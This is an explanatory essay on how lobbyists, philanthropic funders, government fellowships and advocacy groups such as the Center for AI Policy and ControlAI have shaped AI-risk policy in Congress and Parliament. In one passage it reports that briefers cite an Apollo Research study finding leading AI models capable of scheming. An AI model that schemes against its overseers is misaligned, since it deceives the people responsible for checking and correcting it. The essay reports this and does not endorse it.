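The risk-focused community kept growing while attention fell. On July 23, 2024, the Center for AI Safety held a reception on Capitol Hill to launch its Washington operation. More than 100 people came, according to Washington AI Network's *Center for AI Safety hosts DC launch event* (2024). Representative French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, gave the opening remarks, and a CNN correspondent interviewed Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. Four other House members attended, as did the chiefs of staff to Schatz and two other senators. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, then spoke on a panel with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a member of the center's board.

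A guest list is weaker evidence than a vote or a bill because it shows only who accepted an invitation. In a press release that day, Brian Schatz's office (2024) quoted the senator as saying that AI "carries immense risk" and that companies should keep their safety commitments, but he did not mention extinction. Still, an organization known for a one-sentence warning about extinction filled a room with members of Congress and senior staff two months after the Senate plan had disappointed its allies.

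Six days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, sent Congress a letter with more than 45 signatories. They asked Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, a firm basis in law (Gastfriend 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). Parts of the industry were evidently willing to support AI safety research while others fought licensing.

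### Why did lawmakers back off?

Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counts 3,410 lobbyists hired to work on AI in 2023, up from 1,552 the year before, with a person counted again for each client. Most mainly wanted to persuade Washington that fears about AI were overblown, according to *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in September 2024. "The constant theme is don't do what the EU has done," said Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, referring to the European Union's new AI law. Lobbyists often presented themselves as teachers who could explain a confusing technology. Tegmark said competing with them felt like trying to explain something from the front row of a heavy metal concert.

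Nearly all bills fail, so the absence of any AI regulation is poor evidence that the campaign worked, although lawmakers and lobbyists cited it as proof. The timing also weakens their claim, because the number of organizations lobbying on AI almost tripled in 2023, when concern was at its height, and barely changed in 2024, when it fell. Some of that growth was probably a reaction to the attention, and much of it came from hospitals, banks and other businesses with no view on extinction. Politico's account of Obernolte is better evidence, because it puts the conversations before the change in tone, though he may have been receptive from the start.

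Some lawmakers, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, blame money. Hawley was the senior Republican at Altman's hearing and called it a "critical first step." In late 2025 he told Quartz that technology companies were repeating what they had done with social media: "They come in and they flood the zone with money." By then OpenAI's position had also changed, so Congress had lost its most prominent industry advocate for licensing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, accused Altman of now opposing all meaningful regulation.

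Lieu's explanation was that there was no definite harm to legislate against. The people most afraid of AI had partly conceded the point. Hammond had written in 2023 that alignment, unlike job loss or unfairness, had no obvious policy solution, and Bourgon acknowledged in a statement to the Senate that "present-day AI systems do not pose an existential threat." This group did propose specific laws, such as Bengio's burden of proof and Russell's red lines, but a member of Congress who voted for one would have imposed costs on companies to prevent something that had never happened.

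The election calendar explains less of the decline in attention, because a crowded calendar can stop a bill without giving members a reason to worry less about AI. The Associated Press reported that neither chamber was likely to pass AI legislation before the November 2024 election, and in March Young had expected progress "if politics doesn't get in the way."

There is little direct evidence that lawmakers lost interest because the novelty wore off. Young told Politico that the more people learned about AI models, the more comfortable they became with the steps the government had already taken. That comfort could reflect fading novelty, but it could equally reflect successful lobbying or a year of using chatbots without anything terrible happening.

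Lieu's reason probably matters most, because it also helps explain why the lobbying worked. Companies could call the danger speculative, and in 2024 nobody could point to an incident that proved them wrong. If this is right, a serious incident should have revived the concern however many lobbyists the industry hired. The industry did hire many more. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that 6,110 people lobbied on AI in 2025, up from 1,672 at the end of 2022.

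## Who funds the community, and where do its people work?

The risk-focused community was far smaller than this group of lobbyists, and most of its people worked in think tanks or spent a year or two as fellows in government offices. Much of its funding came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their foundation, Good Ventures, makes the grants, and Coefficient Giving recommends them. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy when it recommended the grants that built the community.

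### Grants to think tanks

After the $55 million that launched it in 2019, CSET received another $8 million in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support*, and $38.92 million that August, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. These grants total about $102 million in under three years. CSET, which raises its money outside the university, expected the August grant to fund it through 2025.

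In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Jason Matheny, the founding director, left. Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021, and Open Philanthropy still made the August grant. One of CSET's original goals was to prepare its staff and students for key policy jobs, so his early departure to the White House could also count as a success.

Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and became head of RAND. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He put it into a research fund and a technology policy training program, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. A gift of $10.5 million followed in October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology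 Fellowships and Research (2024)* lists another $2.5 million for the training program and the research fund. In May 2025 a further $2.5 million went partly to a new center on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. RAND's center on technology and security received $6 million sometime after July 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*.

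These five gifts come to $27 million, but the true total is higher. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which draws on tax filings, shows $39.3 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024 alone. The filings include a $10 million grant in 2023 that matches none of the five. Good Ventures was by far RAND's largest foundation donor. RAND also earns money from government contracts, which the filings don't cover.

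Other established think tanks have also received money. The Center for a New American Security, which published Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, received $8.3 million in June 2025 for a program on AI security and stability, according to Good Ventures' *Grants Database*.

### How a Horizon fellow reaches a government desk

The Horizon Institute for Public Service began as a project inside Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, is a political scientist who spent a few months as an OpenAI contractor and then helped launch CSET. While recruiting for CSET, he kept meeting people who understood AI well but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire. He told his story in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023).

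In January 2022 Open Philanthropy put $2.87 million into a fellowship that placed people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks to work on AI or biosecurity. The money paid the fellows and some of their host organizations. The first class had 15 members. Zwetsloot then turned the program into an independent nonprofit.

Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year of independence. In 2024 Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both manage donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let donors give without being named in public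 filings, so the filings don't show whose money it was.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's description of how the program works. Applicants answer written questions, interview, and complete a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. They should know a technology such as AI or biotechnology well but don't need policy experience.

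The fellows train part-time online from January to March. They study how the federal government works, practice writing memos, and spend a weekend in Washington meeting specialists. In April and May they approach the offices where they want to work. Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews, but each office decides whom to take. Most fellows get several offers. They usually start in the summer and stay for a year, with the possibility of a second term. Junior fellows stay for six months and can work only at think tanks.

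Horizon pays the fellow and the host directs the work, so a congressional office can add a full-time specialist without paying a salary. For the 2027 class, base pay is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for ordinary fellows and at least $190,000 for senior ones, plus $17,000 in place of benefits. In 2023, most fellows earned $105,000, and Zwetsloot said he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

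When the host is a federal agency, it can bring in outside staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). The act created an exchange of staff between the federal government and outside institutions, as the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024) explains. The agency finds someone at a university, a state or local government, or an eligible nonprofit, then signs an agreement with that person and their institution covering the job, its length and who pays. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Options for Federal Managers* (2023) includes a blank form.

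The person usually stays on the institution's payroll while working for the government under a federal supervisor. The agency may reimburse the institution for all, some or none of the salary. An assignment can last two years, with an extension of up to two more, and federal conflict-of-interest law applies throughout. Congressional members' offices are not federal agencies, so the IPA does not cover their fellows, although the Washington Examiner describes it as doing so. Those offices host outside-paid fellows under House and Senate ethics rules.

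The Horizon Institute for Public Service's job notice *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026) reports that more than 80 Horizon fellows had taken up full-time placements by January 2026, and that Horizon was training and placing another 35 that year, its largest class yet. In July 2026 Horizon reported that over 90 percent of its alumni had moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. That figure includes alumni who work outside government, so it does not show how many became public servants. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives 50 placements and 100 percent retention, but these figures describe an earlier stage of the program.

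### The conflict-of-interest charge

Politico brought this arrangement to wide attention in October 2023, during Schumer's AI forums. Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Current and former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Others worked at RAND, CSET, or the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, both important in writing AI rules. At the end of the year, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that Open Philanthropy also funded AI or biosecurity staffers in the offices of all three senators helping Schumer.

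Critics feared that these staffers would draw lawmakers' attention to human extinction and away from existing problems such as bias and privacy. Some also suspected a commercial motive. Open Philanthropy, whose supporters had personal and financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Strict safety rules might protect such companies by making it harder for smaller ones to compete.

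Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was inserting the fellows into Congress as staffers, where they might write the industry's rules. "That is a conflict of interest," he said. His description is too simple, because Open Philanthropy makes grants and does not sell AI. But its main donor had money in an AI company, so the concern was reasonable.

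Zwetsloot answered in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the beginning. He said Horizon takes no positions on policy, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and would refuse money from anyone who appeared to be funding the fellowship to get a specific policy. He also rejected the idea that former employees of AI companies would necessarily favor those companies, since some had become quite critical of them.

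This reply addresses direct instructions, but a donor can have influence without giving any. Open Philanthropy filed its 2022 grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and biosecurity, so it evidently expected that more expertise in government would help with those risks. It could get that result just by making it easier for people who knew about AI and biotechnology to work in Washington.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, defended its priorities in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. He said that people had once called the organization's work on pandemics speculative too, and that during COVID it wished it had done more sooner. He acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" about AI but thought people should weigh the arguments rather than dismiss them. This is a reasonable defense of spending on a danger that has not yet happened, but it does not address whether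 a donor should pay the people who advise Congress about that danger.

Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it had much less evidence that they changed what lawmakers did. The three Senate offices with Open Philanthropy–funded staffers later helped produce the May 2024 plan that put off most regulation. If the funding was meant to secure strict rules, it failed in the offices where it was most likely to work.

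Later reporting connects fellows to limits on exports of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon's own profiles describe a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who supported export controls and another who researched them at the Commerce Department. It also reported that Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow when his office helped write letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill, so any such involvement is unconfirmed.

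### Do the fellows even share the concern?

Some people who fear extinction have the opposite complaint about Horizon. A short online post, *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, warned them that Horizon's people were mostly not convinced of existential risk, or "x-risk." One commenter claimed that some fellows were making the danger worse. Another thought Horizon deliberately mixed people worried about extinction with people who wanted good technology policy in general, and considered both goals worthwhile.

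The evidence in this exchange is thin. The author cited conversations with many people and later added that some readers had had different experiences with a minority of Horizon's people. One commenter relied on having met a single fellow a couple of years earlier. Another admitted that their evidence was weak and said Horizon had not answered a request to talk.

A source close to Horizon who had socialized with the fellows told the Washington Examiner that their views on effective altruism and export controls seemed to vary widely. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The newspaper counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology. The fellows' views were probably too mixed for them to lobby together on extinction risk, though a few who cared strongly about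 it could still have had influence if they worked in the right offices.

One commenter suggested asking fellows what they would work on if a senator let them choose any technology issue. This would be a better test than asking whether they care about existential risk, since it is easy to say yes. The answer would also be more useful to Horizon's critics than a donor's name, because a staffer's priorities affect which memos get written and which meetings happen.

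### The Anthropic connection

By 2026 suspicion centered on Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show how Matheny staffed the Biden White House. He brought in Ben Buchanan, a colleague from Georgetown's CSET, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and asked him to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month.

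Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time both men entered government. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained about such appointments in letters to federal agencies. He named Moskovitz in the letters and argued that AI fellows might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people."

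The job, the payments and the investment are documented, but the claim that one led to another is an inference, and parts of it are weak. Because the government reimbursed Georgetown, taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy ultimately paid for Buchanan's time in the White House. Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CSET came two years before Anthropic's first funding round, so it can't have been meant to protect that investment, though the $38.92 million grant came after the round. Chip controls also appealed to security officials and members of Congress who wanted to hold back China's military, whatever they thought about extinction or Anthropic.

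Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledged that donors often back people who already agree with them. Even so, wealthy donors can raise the number of people in government who hold a certain view.

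In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This removed his most obvious personal motive for supporting policies that favor Anthropic. But the charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well, so critics could object that such policies might increase its advocacy budget.

RAND's influence on the Biden administration is better documented. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. Politico also credited RAND with a crucial role in drafting the executive order on AI that Biden signed that month. Matheny had an interest in telling his staff that their work mattered, and analysis can inform a decision without changing it. Still, RAND,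 which received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy that year, appears to have taken an active part in the policymaking.

In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) extended the accusation to organizations that publish warnings about AI.

### Newcomers and established staff

Some of the hostility had little to do with money. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes people who had worked on technology policy for years and were used to practical disputes over copyright, racial profiling or lost jobs. The newcomers, many of them young effective altruists influenced by the San Francisco Bay Area, wanted to talk about the end of humanity. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, thought they stood out for their style as much as their subject, because they made abstract arguments and raised the stakes as high as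 possible.

Several policy professionals mentioned a house in Northwest Washington where young effective altruists lived together while working at think tanks, agencies and congressional offices. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement a cult. Many newcomers were white men from top universities, which did not help them win over Black lawmakers worried about discrimination by existing AI systems. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said existential risks concerned him but stressed that AI was already sorting people's résumés.

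The more serious disagreement was about evidence. One researcher complained that Washington had "skipped entirely over" research into whether there is a risk at all. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, criticized a study by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding that suggested chatbots could help people make biological weapons. She said anyone could find the same information on Google. Berger answered that data about catastrophes is always limited because they have not happened yet. People trained to prevent disasters are more likely to accept that answer than people trained to document harms.

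Several critics would discuss the disagreement with Politico only anonymously because they feared losing grants from funders linked to effective altruism. Connell said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to describe problems as catastrophic to win money from Open Philanthropy. The center denied that its work was directed at existential threats and said it had begun studying large-scale biological dangers long before the first grant. The anonymous accounts are impossible to check, but the fear is plausible in a small field with one dominant funder.

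People in the two camps sometimes worked for the same organization. Zach Graves, who ran the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thought effective altruists gave far too much weight to very unlikely risks. Samuel Hammond, the foundation's senior economist, defended effective altruists, saying they deserved credit for seeing AI coming years before anyone else in Washington. The foundation has also hosted Horizon fellows.

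Ted Lieu heard the newcomers' case in November 2023, at a Capitol Hill screening of a Future of Life Institute film about AI and nuclear war. Emilia Javorsky of the institute urged him to restrict open-source AI. Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement that spring, did not commit to doing so. He told Politico he believed the people warning about extinction were sincere but wondered why so few of them also asked him to regulate facial recognition.

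### Three researchers for every advocate

Nearly all the grants described above paid for research or training. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, considered this a serious mistake. In 2025 he tried to count how many people in the United States worked on AI governance and how many of them spent their time trying to persuade others.

Green-Lowe went through the websites of the organizations he knew, with some help from LinkedIn. He counted people with titles such as "researcher," "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people who worked in government relations or communications as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organizations did. His totals were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to one.

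He compared research to surveying land for builders. One surveyor can save a thousand builders a lot of work, but one builder and five surveyors will finish few houses. He thought researchers had already produced more good ideas than the advocates could present to officials.

The ratio of researchers to advocates depends heavily on whom Green-Lowe left out. He excluded the ten people at his own organization, which has since closed. If all ten were advocates, including them would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He also excluded groups based in Britain. Adding the 64 researchers he found at three of them would raise the ratio to about 4.8. Because he left out government employees and recruitment organizations, the count misses much of Horizon's work. For example, it would probably miss a Horizon fellow in a Senate office, though a fellow at a think tank could count as a researcher.

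Job titles are also a poor guide to who does advocacy, since many researchers brief officials. Green-Lowe allowed for this by supposing that researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as full-time advocates, which would add the equivalent of only ten advocates. But both figures were assumptions, and an official might well listen more closely to a researcher who isn't promoting a bill.

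The list is hard to check because Green-Lowe offered it only privately. One reason he gave was that some groups working on catastrophic risk prefer to look like general think tanks. He also judged quickly, from short biographies, who worked on governing AI. He had a stake in the findings, since most major AI safety funders had declined to fund his advocacy group.

These faults could change the ratio considerably, but Green-Lowe is unlikely to have missed a large lobbying force. Even if the count missed half of the advocates, the whole country would have had only about 110.

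## How do advocates brief a congressional office, and should they lead with extinction?

Advocates who want to warn Congress about AI usually start by emailing a staffer and, if the staffer replies, get about half an hour. They disagree about how to use that time. Some talk about national security and mention extinction only as one danger among several. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) brought a draft law. ControlAI tells lawmakers within minutes that experts fear AI could wipe out humanity. Nearly everything the public knows about these meetings comes from the advocates, who have reasons to think the meetings went well.

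### Fifty to seventy meetings in 2023

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes one round of meetings in unusual detail. In spring 2023, Orpheus, an advocate who uses that name online, was working on policy at the Center for AI Safety. He was helping the center answer a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, and he wanted to know what people in Congress would think of his ideas.

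He first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance, most of whom had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Several encouraged him, but one prominent person told him not to go. The worry was that a clumsy advocate could do harm, for instance by giving an office a bad first impression of the subject.

In May he went to Washington and sent a mass email to staffers who handled technology. In a few lines he explained who he worked for, what the center did and that he was preparing comments for a federal agency. So many staffers replied that he had 50 to 70 meetings in two months, in congressional offices and on Zoom. He doubted he could have got that many meetings on any other subject.

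A chief of staff typically runs a congressional office. The legislative director ranks next, followed by legislative assistants, legislative correspondents, and then interns and fellows. Orpheus mostly met assistants and correspondents, plus a few directors. Rank is an imperfect guide to influence, though, because a member may trust a fellow or even an intern on a technical subject.

He began each meeting by asking whether the staffer had questions about AI or wanted to hear about his work. Most wanted him to start. He introduced himself and the center, said he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, and outlined his ideas, including a licensing system. After the center published its one-sentence statement on extinction, he mentioned that too. Then he took questions. Some staffers asked more about extinction. Others wanted to know what a large language model was, what to do about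 deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without losing to China.

Many also asked whether he had a draft bill. He did not, and the comments he was writing were more than 20 pages long. He later thought he should have brought bill text, a one-page summary and business cards. Afterward he sent everyone the finished comments and wrote personally to the staffers who had seemed most interested.

Orpheus had expected some staffers to laugh at him. Instead, many said they could see how AI might threaten global security, and a few were already worried about something like Skynet. But most had no plans to work on it and were glad that somebody else was. In about one office in ten, staff said the member was very interested and might introduce a bill or help with someone else's. Orpheus met only about four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill. He thought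 most of the trip's value came from finding them.

### How open was Congress?

Orpheus concluded that the Overton window on AI was "extremely wide" because Congress had not yet made up its mind. One reader, who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018, disagreed. The reader said that every item on a staffer's long list of priorities has its own visitors, that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen, and that outside lobbyists write most of the bills. The reader also thought that military and security officials in the United States and China were almost certainly pursuing AI for their own purposes, which would limit what Congress could do about it. But the reader agreed that offices were unusually curious at the time.

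Lawmakers backed away from regulation in 2024, which fits the reader's view slightly better. It does not refute Orpheus, who had warned that the openness might not last and that Congress rarely passes anything. An undecided office is also open to its next visitor, who in 2024 was often a lobbyist for a technology company.

Orpheus usually listed loss of control among other dangers and seldom made it his main point. He said he would emphasize it more if he held the meetings again. In a later review of his account, he wrote that Washington now accepted that AI mattered for national security, so repeating this was less useful. He advised advocates to explain specific dangers, especially misalignment, and to bring specific proposals.

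### The Center for AI Policy's bill

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It later hired people with at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill. Green-Lowe, its director and a former product safety lawyer, thought the AI safety movement had wasted its chance that spring, when Congress was alarmed but the movement had no specific law to offer and no political network to support one. CAIP, a 501(c)(4), tried to supply both.

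By spring 2025, CAIP had counted 406 congressional meetings and 20 events. Green-Lowe said its staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate for 30 minutes about once a quarter. He must have meant a fairly small group, because even if all 406 meetings had taken place in one year, staff could have met only about 100 people four times each. CAIP had two lobbyists to cover Congress's 535 voting members and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

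Green-Lowe estimated that an ordinary staffer, who handles many issues, may have only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. CAIP therefore held events linking AI to subjects that staffers already followed, such as music, education and national security. Eight of these were panel briefings, which reached more than 150 staffers. CAIP invited speakers with impressive credentials and different opinions, and published a report to go with each panel. The main aim was to meet staffers who had never heard of CAIP, but Green-Lowe found that discussing almost any use of AI also brought up some of its dangers.

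CAIP also hosted happy hours where staffers could talk to researchers and other people in AI policy. It got to know industry groups, including the recording industry's trade association, partly because congressional offices kept asking what other organizations thought of its proposals. Members generally want to support bills that have a chance of passing, so they need to know who will object.

On February 24, 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) brought teams from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour. According to CAIP's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, he and congressional staffers tried tools that designed new viruses, faked people's voices and misrepresented drone deployments. One staffer reportedly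 called a demonstration "terrifying." But designing viruses and faking voices are forms of misuse, so a visitor could leave frightened of AI without having thought about loss of control. Green-Lowe told the press that he hoped for a law to protect Americans from "unreliable AI."

CAIP was more explicit in its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, published in April 2024. The bill dealt mainly with the most advanced general-purpose AI. Private auditors would have to examine each of these systems, and a small new federal office could block a system's release if the audit looked inadequate. If a developer, a maker of add-on software and a user caused a catastrophe together, each could be liable for all the damage. Groups of victims could sue once they had suffered at least $1 billion in losses. The largest data centers would have to meet security standards and check who their customers were, and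 wholesalers would have to report selling 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. Officials could intervene immediately if an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

A year later CAIP revised the bill to appeal to Republicans, so that it relied more on private auditors and less on a federal agency. The bill would not have paused AI development. But Green-Lowe pointed out that the government did not even have a list of the country's data centers, and would need this kind of information before it could order a pause.

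The bill still had no powerful sponsor in May 2025. Green-Lowe said CAIP's goal was to make the proposal familiar, so that Congress would have a plan ready if a disaster made it want to act.

CAIP had more success with other people's legislation. It said three influential offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, for example to strengthen a safety office or protect its officials' financial independence. None of these bills passed. CAIP would not name the offices because that would have broken Washington's rules of discretion, so the claim cannot be checked. Publicly, CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. It also endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, who later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments. His letter partly echoed the language of a questionnaire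 that CAIP had sent to candidates.

### Why did it close?

CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year to pay its team of ten. In May 2025 it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly one more month, and Green-Lowe asked the public for donations. The year before, several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. In 2025 Open Philanthropy and most of the other funders he approached turned him down. CAIP did not raise enough and shut down.

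Green-Lowe blamed the funders' lack of political experience. He examined the public biographies of grantmaking staff at five large AI safety funders. Counting people with some relevant experience as fractions, he found the equivalent of 19 researchers and five political experts. He concluded that the grantmakers preferred research because they understood it better. This may well be true of the field in general, but it does not explain why CAIP's fortunes changed so quickly. The funders' staff had presumably been much the same in 2024, when CAIP could raise money faster than it could hire people.

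A former CAIP researcher put more of the blame on CAIP itself. After talking to people who knew the funders, he thought CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff had also disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. Other advocacy groups kept raising money, which supports his view. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

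He also thought funders demanded too much of advocacy groups in general. A bad research paper mostly wastes money, but bad advocacy can turn an issue partisan or lead to a flawed law that is hard to repeal. Some funders had told Green-Lowe that they no longer considered politics an effective way to make AI safer. Others said only that they had better options, or that third parties had advised them against funding CAIP. Funders rarely publish their criticisms of a group, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. There is no sign that CAIP closed because congressional offices had stopped meeting with it.

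### ControlAI's briefing

ControlAI began in October 2023 and at first campaigned on several subjects, including deepfakes. Since late 2024 it has worked only on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. It developed its method of briefing lawmakers in Britain. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how the meetings work.

She started with no contacts in Parliament, so she cold-emailed lawmakers and kept writing to those who did not answer. None of them got angry. A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attend.

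Early in the briefing she shows the lawmaker the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and the list of people who signed it. She found that if she simply said AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker would ask how, and she lacked the authority to make the case alone. When lawmakers see that Nobel Prize winners and the heads of the leading AI companies signed, they want to know why. Some lawmakers suspect the executives of exaggerating to attract investors. She replies that independent scientists signed too, and that some employees gave up valuable shares to speak out.

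She then explains how developers train AI systems and how little they understand about what happens inside those systems. She may describe a study in which Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found that leading models were capable of scheming. To show that voters care, she brings newspaper articles and a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned, in which 87 percent of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release. Finally, she asks the lawmaker to support ControlAI's campaign statement and to suggest a colleague she should meet.

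In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that a lawmaker once interrupted her to ask what he could do about the problem. She now mentions practical steps much earlier. Staffers in Washington had also wanted something concrete, and asked Orpheus for a draft bill. García Martínez also quotes Green-Lowe on how little some American offices knew. He reported that in December 2024 at least five of them were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, and that a few months later a member's district office asked him what a data center was.

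British lawmakers can support the campaign statement without personally predicting extinction or calling for the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. The statement notes that leading scientists and executives have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, says superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Still, it contains the word "extinction," and the staffers and members of Parliament who first saw it told García Martínez that nobody would sign.

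### British, Canadian and American results

ControlAI's figures come from three countries, and people sometimes mix them up. The largest ones are British.

| Country | Whom ControlAI met | Staff | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 140 first briefings by February 2026, 126 of them with lawmakers in person | about 3 | 125 signatures by May 2026, two debates in the House of Lords, a proposed amendment |
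| Canada | about 100 lawmakers in nine months | 1 | several parliamentary hearings |
| United States | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices | about 1 | no published count of signatures |

The American and last British figures come from lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. They disclosed this and let ControlAI comment on a draft. They say the American meetings took place over about nine months, but ControlAI had earlier reported the same totals for five months. ControlAI also advertises more than 100 briefings in Washington since mid-2025, a total that includes briefings of both members and staff. Torres (2026) offers volunteers a one-page guide for a 30-minute meeting, with tips from "140+ congressional briefings." That number matches ControlAI's total for Britain, so "congressional" may be a mistake.

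In Britain, nine out of ten first briefings were with a lawmaker, who could decide on the spot whether to sign. In Washington, most were with staff, who can't sign for the member. The success in Britain therefore shows that legislators will listen to a stranger talk about extinction, but it doesn't show how often a congressional staffer will pass the message on.

In Britain, about one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI met had signed by May 2025. A year later, lgonza and a co-author put the rate at 48.5 percent. García Martínez found the first ten signatures the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and lawmakers felt safer joining a list that already included people they trusted. ControlAI had 125 signatures, but 48.5 percent of roughly 160 meetings is fewer than 80, so some lawmakers must have signed without a meeting.

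lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 lawmakers was a lot. They concluded that ControlAI had recruited lawmakers about as fast as the best of them, with fewer staff and no insider contacts. But the result depends on who counts as a lawmaker. Of the 125 signers, 93 are at Westminster, and only about half of those sit in the House of Commons. The other 32 belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 members of the Commons in about a year, while ControlAI took 16 months to sign up fewer than 50. The People's Pledge also had a popular cause and famous supporters, which ControlAI did not.

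The clearest public sign of ControlAI's involvement in Washington is its support for a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to ensure that AI companies can shut down their systems. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, on Lieu's official website, lists ControlAI among several groups supporting the proposal. Supporting a bill is weaker evidence of influence than suggesting it, and this bill is much more modest than the worldwide ban that ControlAI asks members of Congress to support.

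### What can a count of meetings show?

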